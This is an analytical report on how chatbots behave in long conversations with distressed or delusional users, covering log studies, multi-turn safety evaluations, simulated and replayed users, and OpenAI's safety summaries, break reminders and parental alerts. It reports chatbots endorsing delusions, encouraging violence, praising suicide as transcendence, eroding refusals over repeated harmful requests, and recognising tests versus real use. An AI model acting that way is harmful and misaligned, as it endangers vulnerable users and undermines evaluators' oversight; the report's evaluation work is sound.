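Moore and colleagues studied whole conversations from 19 people, some of whom gave them years of logs. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The longest conversation has 5,067 messages, or more than 2,500 turns, but the median has 14, or about seven turns. One man's median was 6 messages, although his longest conversation had 1,542. Even people who come to serious harm seem to have mostly short conversations and a few very long ones.

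The conversation lengths are approximate. ChatGPT starts a new branch whenever a user edits a message or asks for a new reply, and Moore and colleagues kept only one branch of each conversation. If a person generated ten versions of a reply before the chatbot agreed that it was alive, the count would include only one of them.

Of the 14 people who gave more than one conversation, 12 had their longest one in the first half of their recorded history. This doesn't fit well with the idea that conversations kept getting longer until the person reached a crisis. These people may have moved on to many shorter conversations that continued the same story. One of them pasted the same text into conversation after conversation to bring back the chatbot's personality.

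As with romantic messages, conversations went on unusually long after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or told the user that their ideas had historic importance. It is just as unclear here which caused which.

The study also covers how the chatbot responded to 82 messages about violence towards others. The chatbot encouraged violence in a third of cases according to a chart and the introduction, but in 17 percent according to another passage. The lower figure may be a mistake, since the chart shows 16.7 percent as the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

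The 19 chat logs studied by Moore and colleagues can't show how common delusions are among chatbot users. The researchers found volunteers through a support group, public announcements and journalists, and excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5 percent of their messages, about 1,500 times OpenAI's estimate for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The definitions differ, but most of the gap surely comes from how the researchers chose participants. Two people also wrote or received nearly half of all the messages, so a percentage of messages may largely describe them.

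Researchers also can't tell which features of harmed users' conversations are unusual without logs from heavy users who weren't harmed. The closest data come from Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,664 chats from 237 adult users whom they had not recruited for reporting harm. Those chats average about 100 messages, compared with 82 in the logs from harmed users. Role-play on Character.AI differs from most use of ChatGPT, so this isn't a proper control group, but it does suggest that many people have long conversations without joining a support group.

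### How delusions persist from message to message

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people, gathered in the same project, to study what keeps a delusional conversation going. A classifier marked whether each message endorsed a delusion. Their statistical model then treats each endorsement as a push that makes later endorsements more likely and fades over time. After *t* turns, the strength of a push is

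strength = *β* × *e*^(−*λt*)

where *β* is its initial strength and *λ* is how fast it fades. Its half-life, the number of turns until half the strength is gone, is ln 2 ÷ *λ*. The model measures strength in log-odds, on which an increase of 1 multiplies the odds of an endorsement by about 2.7.

| Who influences whom | Initial strength | Half-life (turns) | Left after 3 turns | Average over the logs |
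|---|---|---|---|---|
| User → chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot → user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| User → same user | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot → itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.55 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message has a large immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect is almost gone three turns later. The chatbot's own earlier replies have the largest average influence, roughly tripling the odds that its next reply endorses a delusion. A single delusional message from the chatbot affects its own later messages only slightly more strongly, and for slightly longer, than one from the user affects the user's later messages. But the chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 percent of their messages and the users in 15.3 percent, so the effects of the chatbots' messages overlapped more.

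A chatbot that has already called the user a prophet tends to stay consistent with that claim, which may help explain the weakening safeguards that OpenAI described in August 2025.

But the model gives little reason to expect turn 200 to be worse than turn 20. If a chatbot endorses a delusion in every third reply, the combined push just after each endorsement rises from 1.25 to 2.14 by the tenth reply, then levels off at about 2.2. The conversation can stay in a bad state, but the chatbot's influence on itself doesn't keep growing. The model also has no term for the turn number, so it can't detect a separate effect of length.

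Mehta and colleagues stress that these patterns in time don't prove cause. Their model fitted the data much worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user, which is evidence against the idea that chatbots merely echo their users. But an unmeasured factor could produce the same pattern. If a user spends an hour on his theory of telepathy and then asks for help with a tax form, endorsements will cluster in the first hour because of the subject, and some of that clustering would appear in the model as influence.

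The labels may make the chatbot seem to influence itself more than it did. The classifier's context was again the three previous messages, which in an alternating conversation include the chatbot's last reply. If that reply was full of prophecy, the classifier might be more likely to label an ambiguous next reply as delusional. Researchers could test this by labelling a sample of replies with the previous reply removed.

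### Better after a chat, worse after a month?

Anthropic found that people sound slightly better by the end of a conversation, while Fang and colleagues found that heavier users do worse. But Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI and found that those who reported more intense use also reported higher well-being. The three results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared different things.

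| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | End of a conversation with its start | Tone of the user's messages | Slightly more positive |
| Fang and colleagues | People who spent more time per day with those who spent less | Questionnaires after four weeks | Worse for heavier users |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who reported more intense use with those who reported less | Well-being, surveyed once | Better overall, but worse when people used it intensely for companionship |

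The first two results can both be true of the same person. A man might come home tired every evening, talk to a chatbot for 25 minutes and feel better. After two weeks he might stop going to the pub on Fridays because the chatbot is easier company. After four weeks, he would have 28 conversations that ended well by Anthropic's method, but the trial's method would class him as a heavy user who had become more dependent and less sociable.

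A good mood at the end of a chat is also weak evidence that the chat helped. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher-than-average ratings to conversations that could distort their view of reality. Anthropic found that Claude pushed back in fewer than 10 percent of supportive conversations, which may partly explain why people leave happier.

The contrast between the trial and the Character.AI survey is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, and they measured intensity by asking how often and how deeply people engaged. Someone who is doing well and loves writing stories with invented characters would score high on both intensity and well-being. People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being overall, and lower still if their use was intense, which is closer to the trial's result. People with smaller social networks were more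 likely to use chatbots this way, so some of these users were probably unhappy before they started.

Personal conversations had mixed effects in the trial, where the researchers assigned topics at random. People given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but also less dependent on the chatbot. Among people who chatted for a long time each day, discussing impersonal topics was associated with more dependence. Most people would call it companionship when someone seeks out a chatbot because nobody else is awake, but not when a participant answers a set question about a treasured memory.

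The best way to test whether feeling better today goes with doing worse next month is to measure both in the same people. The trial nearly did this, because participants reported their mood after each daily chat and their loneliness at the start and end. An analyst could use those records to check whether the people who felt best after chatting later saw less of their friends.

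## Do tests of long conversations predict what happens in real ones?

Before a developer releases a model, its evidence about late turns has to come from tests, because there is no live traffic to measure. In the kind of test that takes the least work, the tester prepares a conversation up to a late turn, and the model writes only the next reply. The prepared conversations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) include bad replies from older models. A model can pass by recovering from those replies, but the test doesn't show whether it would have given them itself.

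In a simulated conversation, a second language model plays the user. The tester gives this model a character and a goal, such as getting the chatbot to agree that the neighbours are spying on him, and the model responds to each of the chatbot's messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes tests of this kind for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, with simulated users designed to be realistic but difficult. A grader checks every chatbot reply in these conversations, but only the last one in OpenAI's standard tests.

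People can also play the user. *ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a test by Common Sense Media, an American media and technology watchdog. Its researchers posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new ChatGPT accounts and spent up to an hour discussing suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. This kind of test covers the whole product, including the alerts to parents, and only a handful of alerts arrived. OpenAI objected that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. The new accounts also had no history, so the test can't show how ChatGPT responds to a teenager who has confided in it for months.

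### What a score on hard cases means

OpenAI built the new tests in its October 2025 addendum around its models' failures, so the error rates don't represent live traffic and can differ widely from live results.

Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 long conversations in a week and fails in 100 of them. The developer turns those 100 into a test and trains a new model that passes 95 percent of it. The old model scores 0 percent, although it handled 99 percent of the live conversations well. The new model's total number of failures also depends on the other 9,900 conversations. If it fails in 50 of those, it has 55 failures in total, about half as many as the old model, but if it fails in 200, it has 205, about twice as many.

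OpenAI's October 2025 claim of "over 95% reliability" in long conversations comes from a test like this. OpenAI based the conversations on real situations, including requests for self-harm or suicide instructions. It didn't define "long" or say whether the 95 percent refers to replies or conversations. If it refers to replies, and each reply has an independent 5 percent chance of failure, a conversation with 20 replies has a 36 percent chance of containing no failures. But if the failures are concentrated in a few conversations, up to 95 percent of conversations could contain none.

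The same model can also score differently from one report to another. In the October addendum, ChatGPT's August model scored 50.7 percent on emotional reliance. Sixteen days later, in the GPT-5.1 addendum, it scored 68.8 percent. The October model's score on requests for self-harm instructions also rose, from 89.0 to 94.3 percent. OpenAI had cautioned that the new tests might evolve, so a change between reports may come from the test rather than the chatbot.

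### Where the 86 and 99 percent come from

The newest scores for long conversations are the ones Digital Trends reported for simulated conversations about self-harm, about 99 percent for newer models and 86 percent for an earlier one. The lower figure is probably the score of GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's July 2026 system card, which gives these results for its reasoning models:

| Model | Replies within policy, simulated self-harm conversations |
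|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.6% |

The 99 percent score appears in neither this card nor the card for the August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). It presumably belongs to the later GPT-6 models. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests drawn from live use.

If this is right, using the earlier model as the baseline makes progress look steadier than it was. GPT-5.4 had already reached 97.7 percent, and the next two models did worse. The gain over GPT-5.4 is about one percentage point, which would still cut the share of bad replies roughly in half.

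### Safety rates by turn

OpenAI's system cards give one average per test, so they don't show at which turn replies get worse. Salmani and Lewis publish rates at different turns for three smaller models that anyone can download. The same model played both the chatbot and a user who kept pursuing one of two harmful requests.

The short experiment generated two versions of every message, which produced 2,048 possible conversations of six replies, and repeated this ten times. The long experiment ran 2,500 conversations of 51 replies for each model and request. The table shows the share of replies that an automated judge labelled safe.

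| Model | Request | Reply 1 | Reply 6 | Reply 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) | Weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) | Weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B (Google) | Weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

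In every row, at least two thirds of the decline had happened by the sixth reply, so a six-turn test would have found most of it. The decline continued over the next 45 turns, but much more slowly.

These figures are shares of all replies rather than per-turn risks. The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, and a model that has already explained half of a procedure may go on to explain the other half.

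The results also depend on the judge, Meta's classifier Llama Guard 4. Salmani and Lewis left checks by people and other classifiers to future work. The decline would still be real if Llama Guard 4 were too strict by the same amount at every turn, though the percentages would be wrong, but part of the decline would be an error if the classifier became stricter in late turns.

Salmani and Lewis did not isolate the effect of length. They also tested only two requests, and few real users make the same forbidden request 51 times. The table is better evidence that late failures can happen than of how often they happen.

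### Tests by outside researchers

Other models have stayed safe for longer. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* reports on an April 2026 study by researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London. They tested five models with a fictional man called Lee, who starts out wondering whether the world is a simulation and becomes delusional over 116 turns.

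Only Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant came out as low-risk. Claude urged Lee to log off. GPT-5.2 refused to write his family a letter explaining his theories and suggested a different message. Grok 4.1 Fast praised him when he described suicide as a form of transcendence, and GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro also went along with his delusions.

The study suggests that late failures are avoidable, since all five models faced the same escalating story. It can't isolate the effect of length, because Lee's messages are also more alarming at turn 100 than at turn 5. And one character can't represent everyone who becomes delusional.

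Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems, simulated far more conversations, over 50,000 with 77 model versions, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*. It found that current chatbots almost never explicitly encourage suicide, but they often still help when someone asks for a story or role-play about their own death. Older models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions in up to 82 percent of simulated chats.

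Even rare failures can affect many people. The test averaged about 650 conversations per version. A version with no failures in 650 conversations could still have a true failure rate as high as 0.46 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. If each of the 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent had one such conversation with ChatGPT, that rate would mean about 5,500 failures a week.

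### When live data contradict a test

The most direct way to find out whether tests predict live behaviour is to measure the same model in both settings. OpenAI has published a few such comparisons, made while trying out new models on some of its users. The table compares each model with its predecessor, using figures from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 addendum and its August 2026 card.

| New model and subject | Score in the test | Early live measurement |
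|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, mental health | Fell from 94.4% to 88.3% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, emotional reliance | Fell from 98.6% to 94.5% | Worse, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, mental health | Rose from 46.6% to 68.4% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking, emotional reliance | Fell from 81.2% to 78.5% | Better, high confidence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August), self-harm | Fell from 96.7% to 90.1% | No increase in undesired replies |

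The test and the live measurement agree in only two of the five rows. OpenAI had high confidence in only one of the live results, and that result contradicts the test.

The last row is the most relevant to long conversations, because its scores come from simulated users. The share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3 to 9.9 percent, but OpenAI saw no increase in its live experiment. It said it would investigate the discrepancy.

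One possible reason is that the simulated users were too unlike real ones. Another is that OpenAI may have tested the model without the additional protections that surround it in ChatGPT, as it does in its standard safety tests. Those protections could have caught the extra failures.

The test may also have been right, with the live experiment unable to detect the problem. Suppose only 2 percent of ChatGPT's replies to people at risk of self-harm come in conversations like the simulated ones. If the rate of unsafe replies in those conversations rises from 3.3 to 9.9 percent and stays at 1 percent everywhere else, the overall rate rises from 1.05 to 1.18 percent. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its live experiments were small and had wide error bars, so it could easily miss a change of that size. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to report live results for long conversations separately.

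### How simulated users differ from real ones

Alcobaça and colleagues compared the 4,000 real Nubank conversations described earlier with 1,000 simulated ones about the same subject.

| | Real customers | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Median turns | 3 | 6 |
| Conversations with at most 2 turns | 36.8% | 16.4% |
| Conversations with 8 or more turns | 10.6% | 25.2% |
| 95th percentile of turns | 10 | 8 |
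| Median words typed by the customer | 19 | 111 |

The simulated customers were much more talkative than the real ones, but the simulator stopped every conversation at eight turns. None could reach ten turns, the 95th percentile for real customers. The test therefore overrepresented fairly long conversations and left out the longest ones.

Even so, the simulation ranked the four versions of the chatbot almost correctly. In five of the six pairs, the version that failed less often with simulated customers also failed less often with real ones, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.74. Four versions are too few to prove much, since a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six. But a cruder simulator, a language model instructed to act like a customer, ranked the best version last.

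After two changes did well in simulation, Nubank tried them on real customers. One raised the share of customers who solved their problem without asking for a person by 4.9 percentage points, and the other by 8.8. This is good evidence that imperfect simulated users can help find improvements. It doesn't show how many good changes the simulation rejected, because those never reached customers. A person in crisis is also presumably harder to simulate than someone waiting for a bank card.

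Models can also often tell a test from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of coding, maths and alignment tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. None of those tests concerned people in distress, but a model that can recognise a simulated user may still behave better with that user than with a real one.

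### Replaying real conversations

The same researchers used replay, in which a new model replaces one reply in a real conversation, so no users have to be invented. They compared replay with OpenAI's hard-case tests in 13 instances where the live rate of some kind of disallowed reply had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 instances, and the hard-case tests did so in 7, which is about what chance would produce.

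This is the strongest evidence that high scores on hard cases predict live rates poorly. But it covers disallowed content in general and conversations of all lengths, so the hard-case tests might predict rates better for late turns alone. Replay's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change, and one was too low by a factor of 21.

The July 2026 system card shows that the two kinds of test can give very different estimates of the same improvement. With simulated users, the share of unsafe replies in mental health conversations fell from 18 percent for GPT-5.5 to 0.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 95 percent reduction. Using replay, OpenAI forecast a fall of roughly 40 percent in live traffic, from 0.03 to 0.02 percent of replies. The rates aren't comparable, because most live replies have nothing to do with mental health. But a reader who saw only the simulated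 result would expect a much larger improvement in live use than OpenAI forecast.

The forecast also depends on how the developer samples conversations. The researchers drew users' turns at random for their study, which gives long conversations more weight. OpenAI drew conversations at random for the July card and replaced only the final reply in each. In the earlier example of 900 conversations with 3 turns and 100 with 50, 52 percent of all replies come at turn 11 or later, but only 10 percent of final replies do. If the unsafe rate were 0.01 percent in the first ten turns and 0.1 percent after that, drawing turns would give the actual rate across all replies, 0.057 percent, while drawing final replies would give 0.019 percent, which is two thirds too low.

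Outsiders can replay conversations from WildChat, the public collection. When the researchers did this, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64 percent of the time, which is better than chance. But WildChat's conversations are short, so they offer little material for studying turn 80.

### Weighting test results by real lengths

A developer that knows its live distribution of lengths can use it to correct a test. For each band of turns, it multiplies the unsafe rate in the test by the share of live replies that fall in the band, and then adds up the results:

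estimated live rate = sum over bands of (share of live replies × unsafe rate in the test)

In this invented example, the test has many more late turns than live traffic:

| Turns | Share of test replies | Share of live replies | Unsafe replies in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 20% | 90% | 1% |
| 11 to 50 | 40% | 9% | 4% |
| After 50 | 40% | 1% | 10% |

The plain average for the test is 5.8 percent, but the weighted estimate is 1.36 percent. Replies after turn 50 account for more than two thirds of the unsafe replies in the test, but only about 7 percent of those expected in live use.

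This corrects only for length. If every simulated user is in distress and most real users aren't, the estimate will still be far too high. The developer therefore needs a separate weight for each combination of length and level of distress, which requires classifying live conversations.

Weighting also can't make up for conversation lengths missing from the test. At Nubank, at least 5 percent of real conversations reach ten turns, but the simulation had none that long, so it can't show how the chatbot behaves in them. The developer can use live data to find which lengths to add to the test.

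After the release, the developer can compare its estimate with the live rate in each band. Suppose 10 percent of replies after turn 50 were unsafe in the test, but the live classifier flags only 2 percent of those to equally distressed users. Either the simulated users were harder to handle than real ones, or the classifier misses most of the late failures. To find out, the developer can run the classifier on the simulated conversations, where clinicians can grade every reply without reading anyone's private messages. If the classifier catches nearly all the unsafe replies there, the simulated users are the likelier explanation. But this check may overstate the classifier's accuracy on real conversations, because a simulated user who explains everything in full sentences gives it more evidence than a real person who types three words.

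## What do developers do when a warning sign appears late?

Developers can use a classifier's labels to calculate weekly percentages, but they can also use a label to trigger an action while the conversation is still going on. The chatbot may reply more cautiously, the app may suggest a break, or the company may write to a parent. Statistical corrections can account for labeling errors in a percentage, but they can't undo a mistaken action that affected one person.

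In the earlier example of psychosis and mania, a classifier flagged 1.3 million people, of whom 39 percent showed the signs. A developer that knows the classifier's error rates can work out the true share of users who show the signs. But it can't tell which 800,000 people the classifier flagged wrongly, so if it contacted everyone flagged, most would not have shown the signs.

A live system also has less text to work with. At turn 40 it has only the first 40 turns, while an analyst counting flags a month later can also read turn 60, where the user explains that he was rehearsing a monologue. How quickly the system must work depends on the action. A safer reply has to be ready within seconds, while OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour.

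The harm from a false alarm also depends on the action. An unnecessary hotline number may briefly irritate a novelist, but an unnecessary message to a parent can violate a teenager's privacy, or endanger her if the parent is violent. OpenAI accepts some false alarms of this kind, arguing in a statement quoted in eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens* that it is "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent.

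Detecting distress while users are chatting is fairly new at OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when the company's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. The Raine family's lawyers say OpenAI's systems scored Adam's messages as he sent them. If so, a score did not mean that anyone would act on it.

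### Safety summaries

Suppose a man spends Monday evening telling a chatbot about his rage at a former colleague. On Thursday he opens a new thread and asks which door the staff of an office use after six. The question looks harmless unless the chatbot has some record of Monday's conversation.

On May 14, 2026, OpenAI announced "safety summaries" for cases where a warning sign appears late. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short, factual notes about earlier context that matters for safety. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited, unspecified time. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation to consider and how long the note should influence replies.

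The time limit on notes is a compromise. If notes expired after a month, a man who described a suicide plan in March would look like a new user in May, but if they never expired, what he wrote on one bad night could affect the chatbot's replies to him for years.

OpenAI distinguishes its safety summaries from ChatGPT's general memory, which personalises replies. In an exchange reported in Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a tester posing as a teenager described three days without sleep, voices and secret messages, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from memory, but also recommended speaking to an adult. Because the two are separate, a safety summary might have survived the deletion, but the tester had no way to check.

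### What the tests of safety summaries show

OpenAI tested the May update on difficult conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. It reported how much the rate of safe replies improved but gave no starting rates. It also gave none when it announced a fall in non-compliant replies in October 2025.

The improvements do limit what the starting rates could have been, because no rate can exceed 100 percent. If they are relative increases, the highest possible starting rate is 100 percent divided by one plus the improvement:

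| Test | Subject | Improvement | Highest possible starting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation | Harm to others | 16% | 86% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Harm to others | 52% | 66% |

If OpenAI meant percentage points, the limits are even lower. Either way, ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The limits hold unless "improved by 50%" means that unsafe replies fell by half, which is a less natural reading of OpenAI's wording.

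The summaries probably explain little of the gain within single conversations, because the model usually already has the earlier messages. OpenAI had also trained the model to use context better, which seems the more likely cause.

OpenAI also graded the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factuality. Some notes could still be badly wrong with that factuality score. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average would be about 4.33 if five notes in six were perfect and the sixth got the lowest score. An error in a note can also do more damage than an error in a reply, because it may affect later conversations. If a note records a novelist's murder plot as her own intention, she may get guarded answers for as long as OpenAI keeps the note.

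These scores cover only the notes the system wrote, so they don't measure how often it failed to write one when it should have. Without a note, the man would get a helpful answer about the door on Thursday. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without notes, so the notes don't seem to make ordinary chats worse.

Common Sense Media's tests suggest that ChatGPT still has trouble telling when a teenager needs help. The organization's psychiatrists judged in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. After the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, ChatGPT gave none in 26 percent of those cases. Yet it gave one for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which called for it. More caution would reduce the misses but add unnecessary referrals, so ChatGPT needs to get better at recognizing which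 prompts call for a crisis resource.

After OpenAI launched its new teen settings, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33 percent to 23 percent. Common Sense Media cautions that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the settings may not have caused the drop.

Other parts of the app did not seem to take the danger into account. Far into a conversation about hearing voices, ChatGPT prompted the tester to choose between two versions of a reply. An hour into one about disordered eating, it prompted the tester for an App Store rating.

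### Break reminders

Break reminders depend only on elapsed time. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the idea came from the company's study with MIT that included the 28-day trial. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company didn't act on the suggestion for months. Storyboard18's *OpenAI introduces new features to combat emotional dependence on ChatGPT* (2025) reported that OpenAI introduced reminders in August 2025. OpenAI made them more frequent for teenagers in July 2026.

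In ChatGPT for Teens, the reminder should appear after 90 minutes of use within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections*. The 90 minutes don't have to be continuous, so a boy who chats for an hour, eats dinner for half an hour and comes back would get his reminder after another 30 minutes of chatting.

OpenAI's October 2026 report on teenagers found that users took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder appeared (Geo News, 2026). Some of those teenagers would have stopped anyway, since many people are close to finishing their homework or going to bed after an hour and a half, so this result doesn't show that the reminders worked.

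If teenagers who have been chatting for 90 minutes have a 12 percent chance of stopping in any given minute, 47 percent of them will stop within five minutes even without a reminder. If the chance is 3 percent a minute, only 14 percent will stop without one, so a 47 percent stopping rate after a reminder would mean the reminder had a large effect. OpenAI's figure is consistent with either no effect or a large one.

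To find out whether the reminders make people stop, OpenAI needs a comparison group. It could randomly delay some reminders by ten minutes and compare how many people in each group stop within five minutes of when the reminder was originally due. The trial could be small because stopping is so common. If 47 percent stopped with a reminder and 40 percent without, about 800 conversations in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Existing records could also give a rough answer. If the share of people who stop jumps just after minute 90, the reminder is probably the reason.

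The choice of outcome measure matters as much as the comparison. A girl who closes one chat and opens another has ended the conversation without taking a break. A pause of a few minutes may only mean that she is reading a long answer. Total chat time over the rest of the evening would better measure whether reminders reduce use.

It is also unclear whether the reminders follow the 90-minute rule. Common Sense Media's testers got only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages. They got none in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. If the software tracks the length of a single chat, it would not catch a teenager who spends a whole evening in twenty short ones. OpenAI's result does not cover that pattern of use either.

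### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced alerts to parents along with parental controls in September 2025. The alerts go only to parents who have linked their account to their child's. They first covered suicide, self-harm and violence, and OpenAI added eating disorders with ChatGPT for Teens.

Common Sense Media used the new-account test described earlier to find out what triggers an alert. The testers linked each account to a parent account before chatting, then played four teenagers in crisis. One was a 14-year-old who has an abusive father and asks for a suicide plan, and another was a 16-year-old who hides that she makes herself vomit. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the testers made explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges on. None of the accounts produced an alert.

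The four alerts that did arrive came from two accounts that Common Sense Media used for its wider tests:

| | New accounts | Account tested before the launch | Account tested after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Up to an hour of chat each | 990 over several weeks | 450 |
| Prompts that called for a crisis resource | Explicit disclosures throughout | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | None arrived | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within the hour of testing on the topic |

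Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of sensitive conversations rather than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework would get little protection the first time she mentions suicide.

OpenAI objected that the parental controls may not have been fully active. It told Common Sense Media that the parent's and the teenager's accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. Education Week's *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes* (2026) reports that OpenAI also blamed technical errors. Common Sense Media checked its new accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and stood by its findings.

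The accounts linked for longer are the best evidence against OpenAI's explanation, but they don't prove that history made the difference. The accounts that produced alerts had also sent far more messages, and at least one of them was paid, while the new ones were free. Also, Common Sense Media dates the first alert after the launch to August 28, three days after that round of testing began. Unless the account was already in use before testing began, it had only days of sensitive history rather than weeks.

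A better test would use accounts that parents had linked a month earlier, half with past chats about homework and half with past chats about distress, and then run the same explicit conversation on every account. OpenAI could answer the question more easily by publishing its rule for sending alerts, but that might also help teenagers avoid them.

Even if OpenAI is right about the three hours, a parent who links the accounts because she is worried about that night gets no alert when she most expects one. OpenAI added the requirement to its help page only after reviewing the draft report. Common Sense Media also points out that some mental health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

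California's Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, takes effect in July 2027 and sets requirements for crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks. The Los Angeles Times reports that ChatGPT failed Common Sense Media's tests tied to those requirements. Common Sense Media sponsored the law and OpenAI endorsed it. The OpenAI Foundation also helps fund the institute that ran the tests.

### Human review

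Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told the technology site Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before the company notifies a parent, and that it aims to notify the parent within an hour of the message (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). This review protects families from false alarms, but it delays alerts.

Suppose a million teenagers have linked accounts and 0.15 percent of them write about suicide plans in a given week, the share OpenAI estimated for all users. If the classifier flags each of these 1,500 people once, but only one flag in five is correct, reviewers get 7,500 flags a week, or about 45 an hour. Four reviewers who spend five minutes on each flag can handle 48 an hour, which seems to be enough.

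But teenagers chat more at some hours than others. If 135 flags an hour arrive for three hours one evening, about 260 will be waiting at the end, and the last will take more than five hours to reach a reviewer. To meet a one-hour target, a company has to staff for its busiest evenings or review the most serious flags first. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* (Torney and Radesky), Common Sense Media asked how long alerts take and how often the system fails to send one. An average delay would not fully answer the first question, because it could be short even if every alert on a Sunday night came too late.

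A quick review can still lead to a disputed decision. In June 2025, OpenAI closed the account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had discussed gun violence scenarios. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) cites *Wall Street Journal* reporting that some employees urged the company to tell the authorities and that it decided not to. Eight months later, the user killed eight people, six of them at a school.

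Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that lawsuits over the attack allege OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. In either case, the warning came months before the attack, so the dispute is about how the company responded.

### How interventions change later telemetry

When a safeguard works, it also changes the data. For example, if a reminder or helpline referral ends a conversation at turn 40 that would otherwise have lasted 80 turns, the developer's data won't include the later turns.

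Ending high-risk conversations can make late turns look safer than they are. Suppose 1,000 conversations reach turn 40. In 200 of them, the chance of an unsafe reply during the next 40 turns is 10 percent, and in the other 800 it is 1 percent. Without an intervention, the expected number of conversations with an unsafe reply in those turns is 28, or 2.8 percent. If the developer ends 150 of the high-risk conversations at turn 40, the expected number among the remaining 850 is 13, or 1.5 percent. The late-turn rate falls by almost half, although the chatbot's replies are no safer than before.

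The intervention's benefit depends on what the 150 people do next. If they stop chatting for the night, it has prevented about 15 unsafe replies. If they continue in a new conversation at the same risk, those replies still occur, but the telemetry records them in the first 40 turns of other conversations.

When a developer closes an account, the record of that account ends, but the user may continue on another one. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI said it found only after the attack. Mother Jones reported that from June 2025 to February 2026, the attacker repeatedly used ChatGPT to discuss building and using guns. A developer that measured only activity on the closed account would count no further warning signs after the ban.

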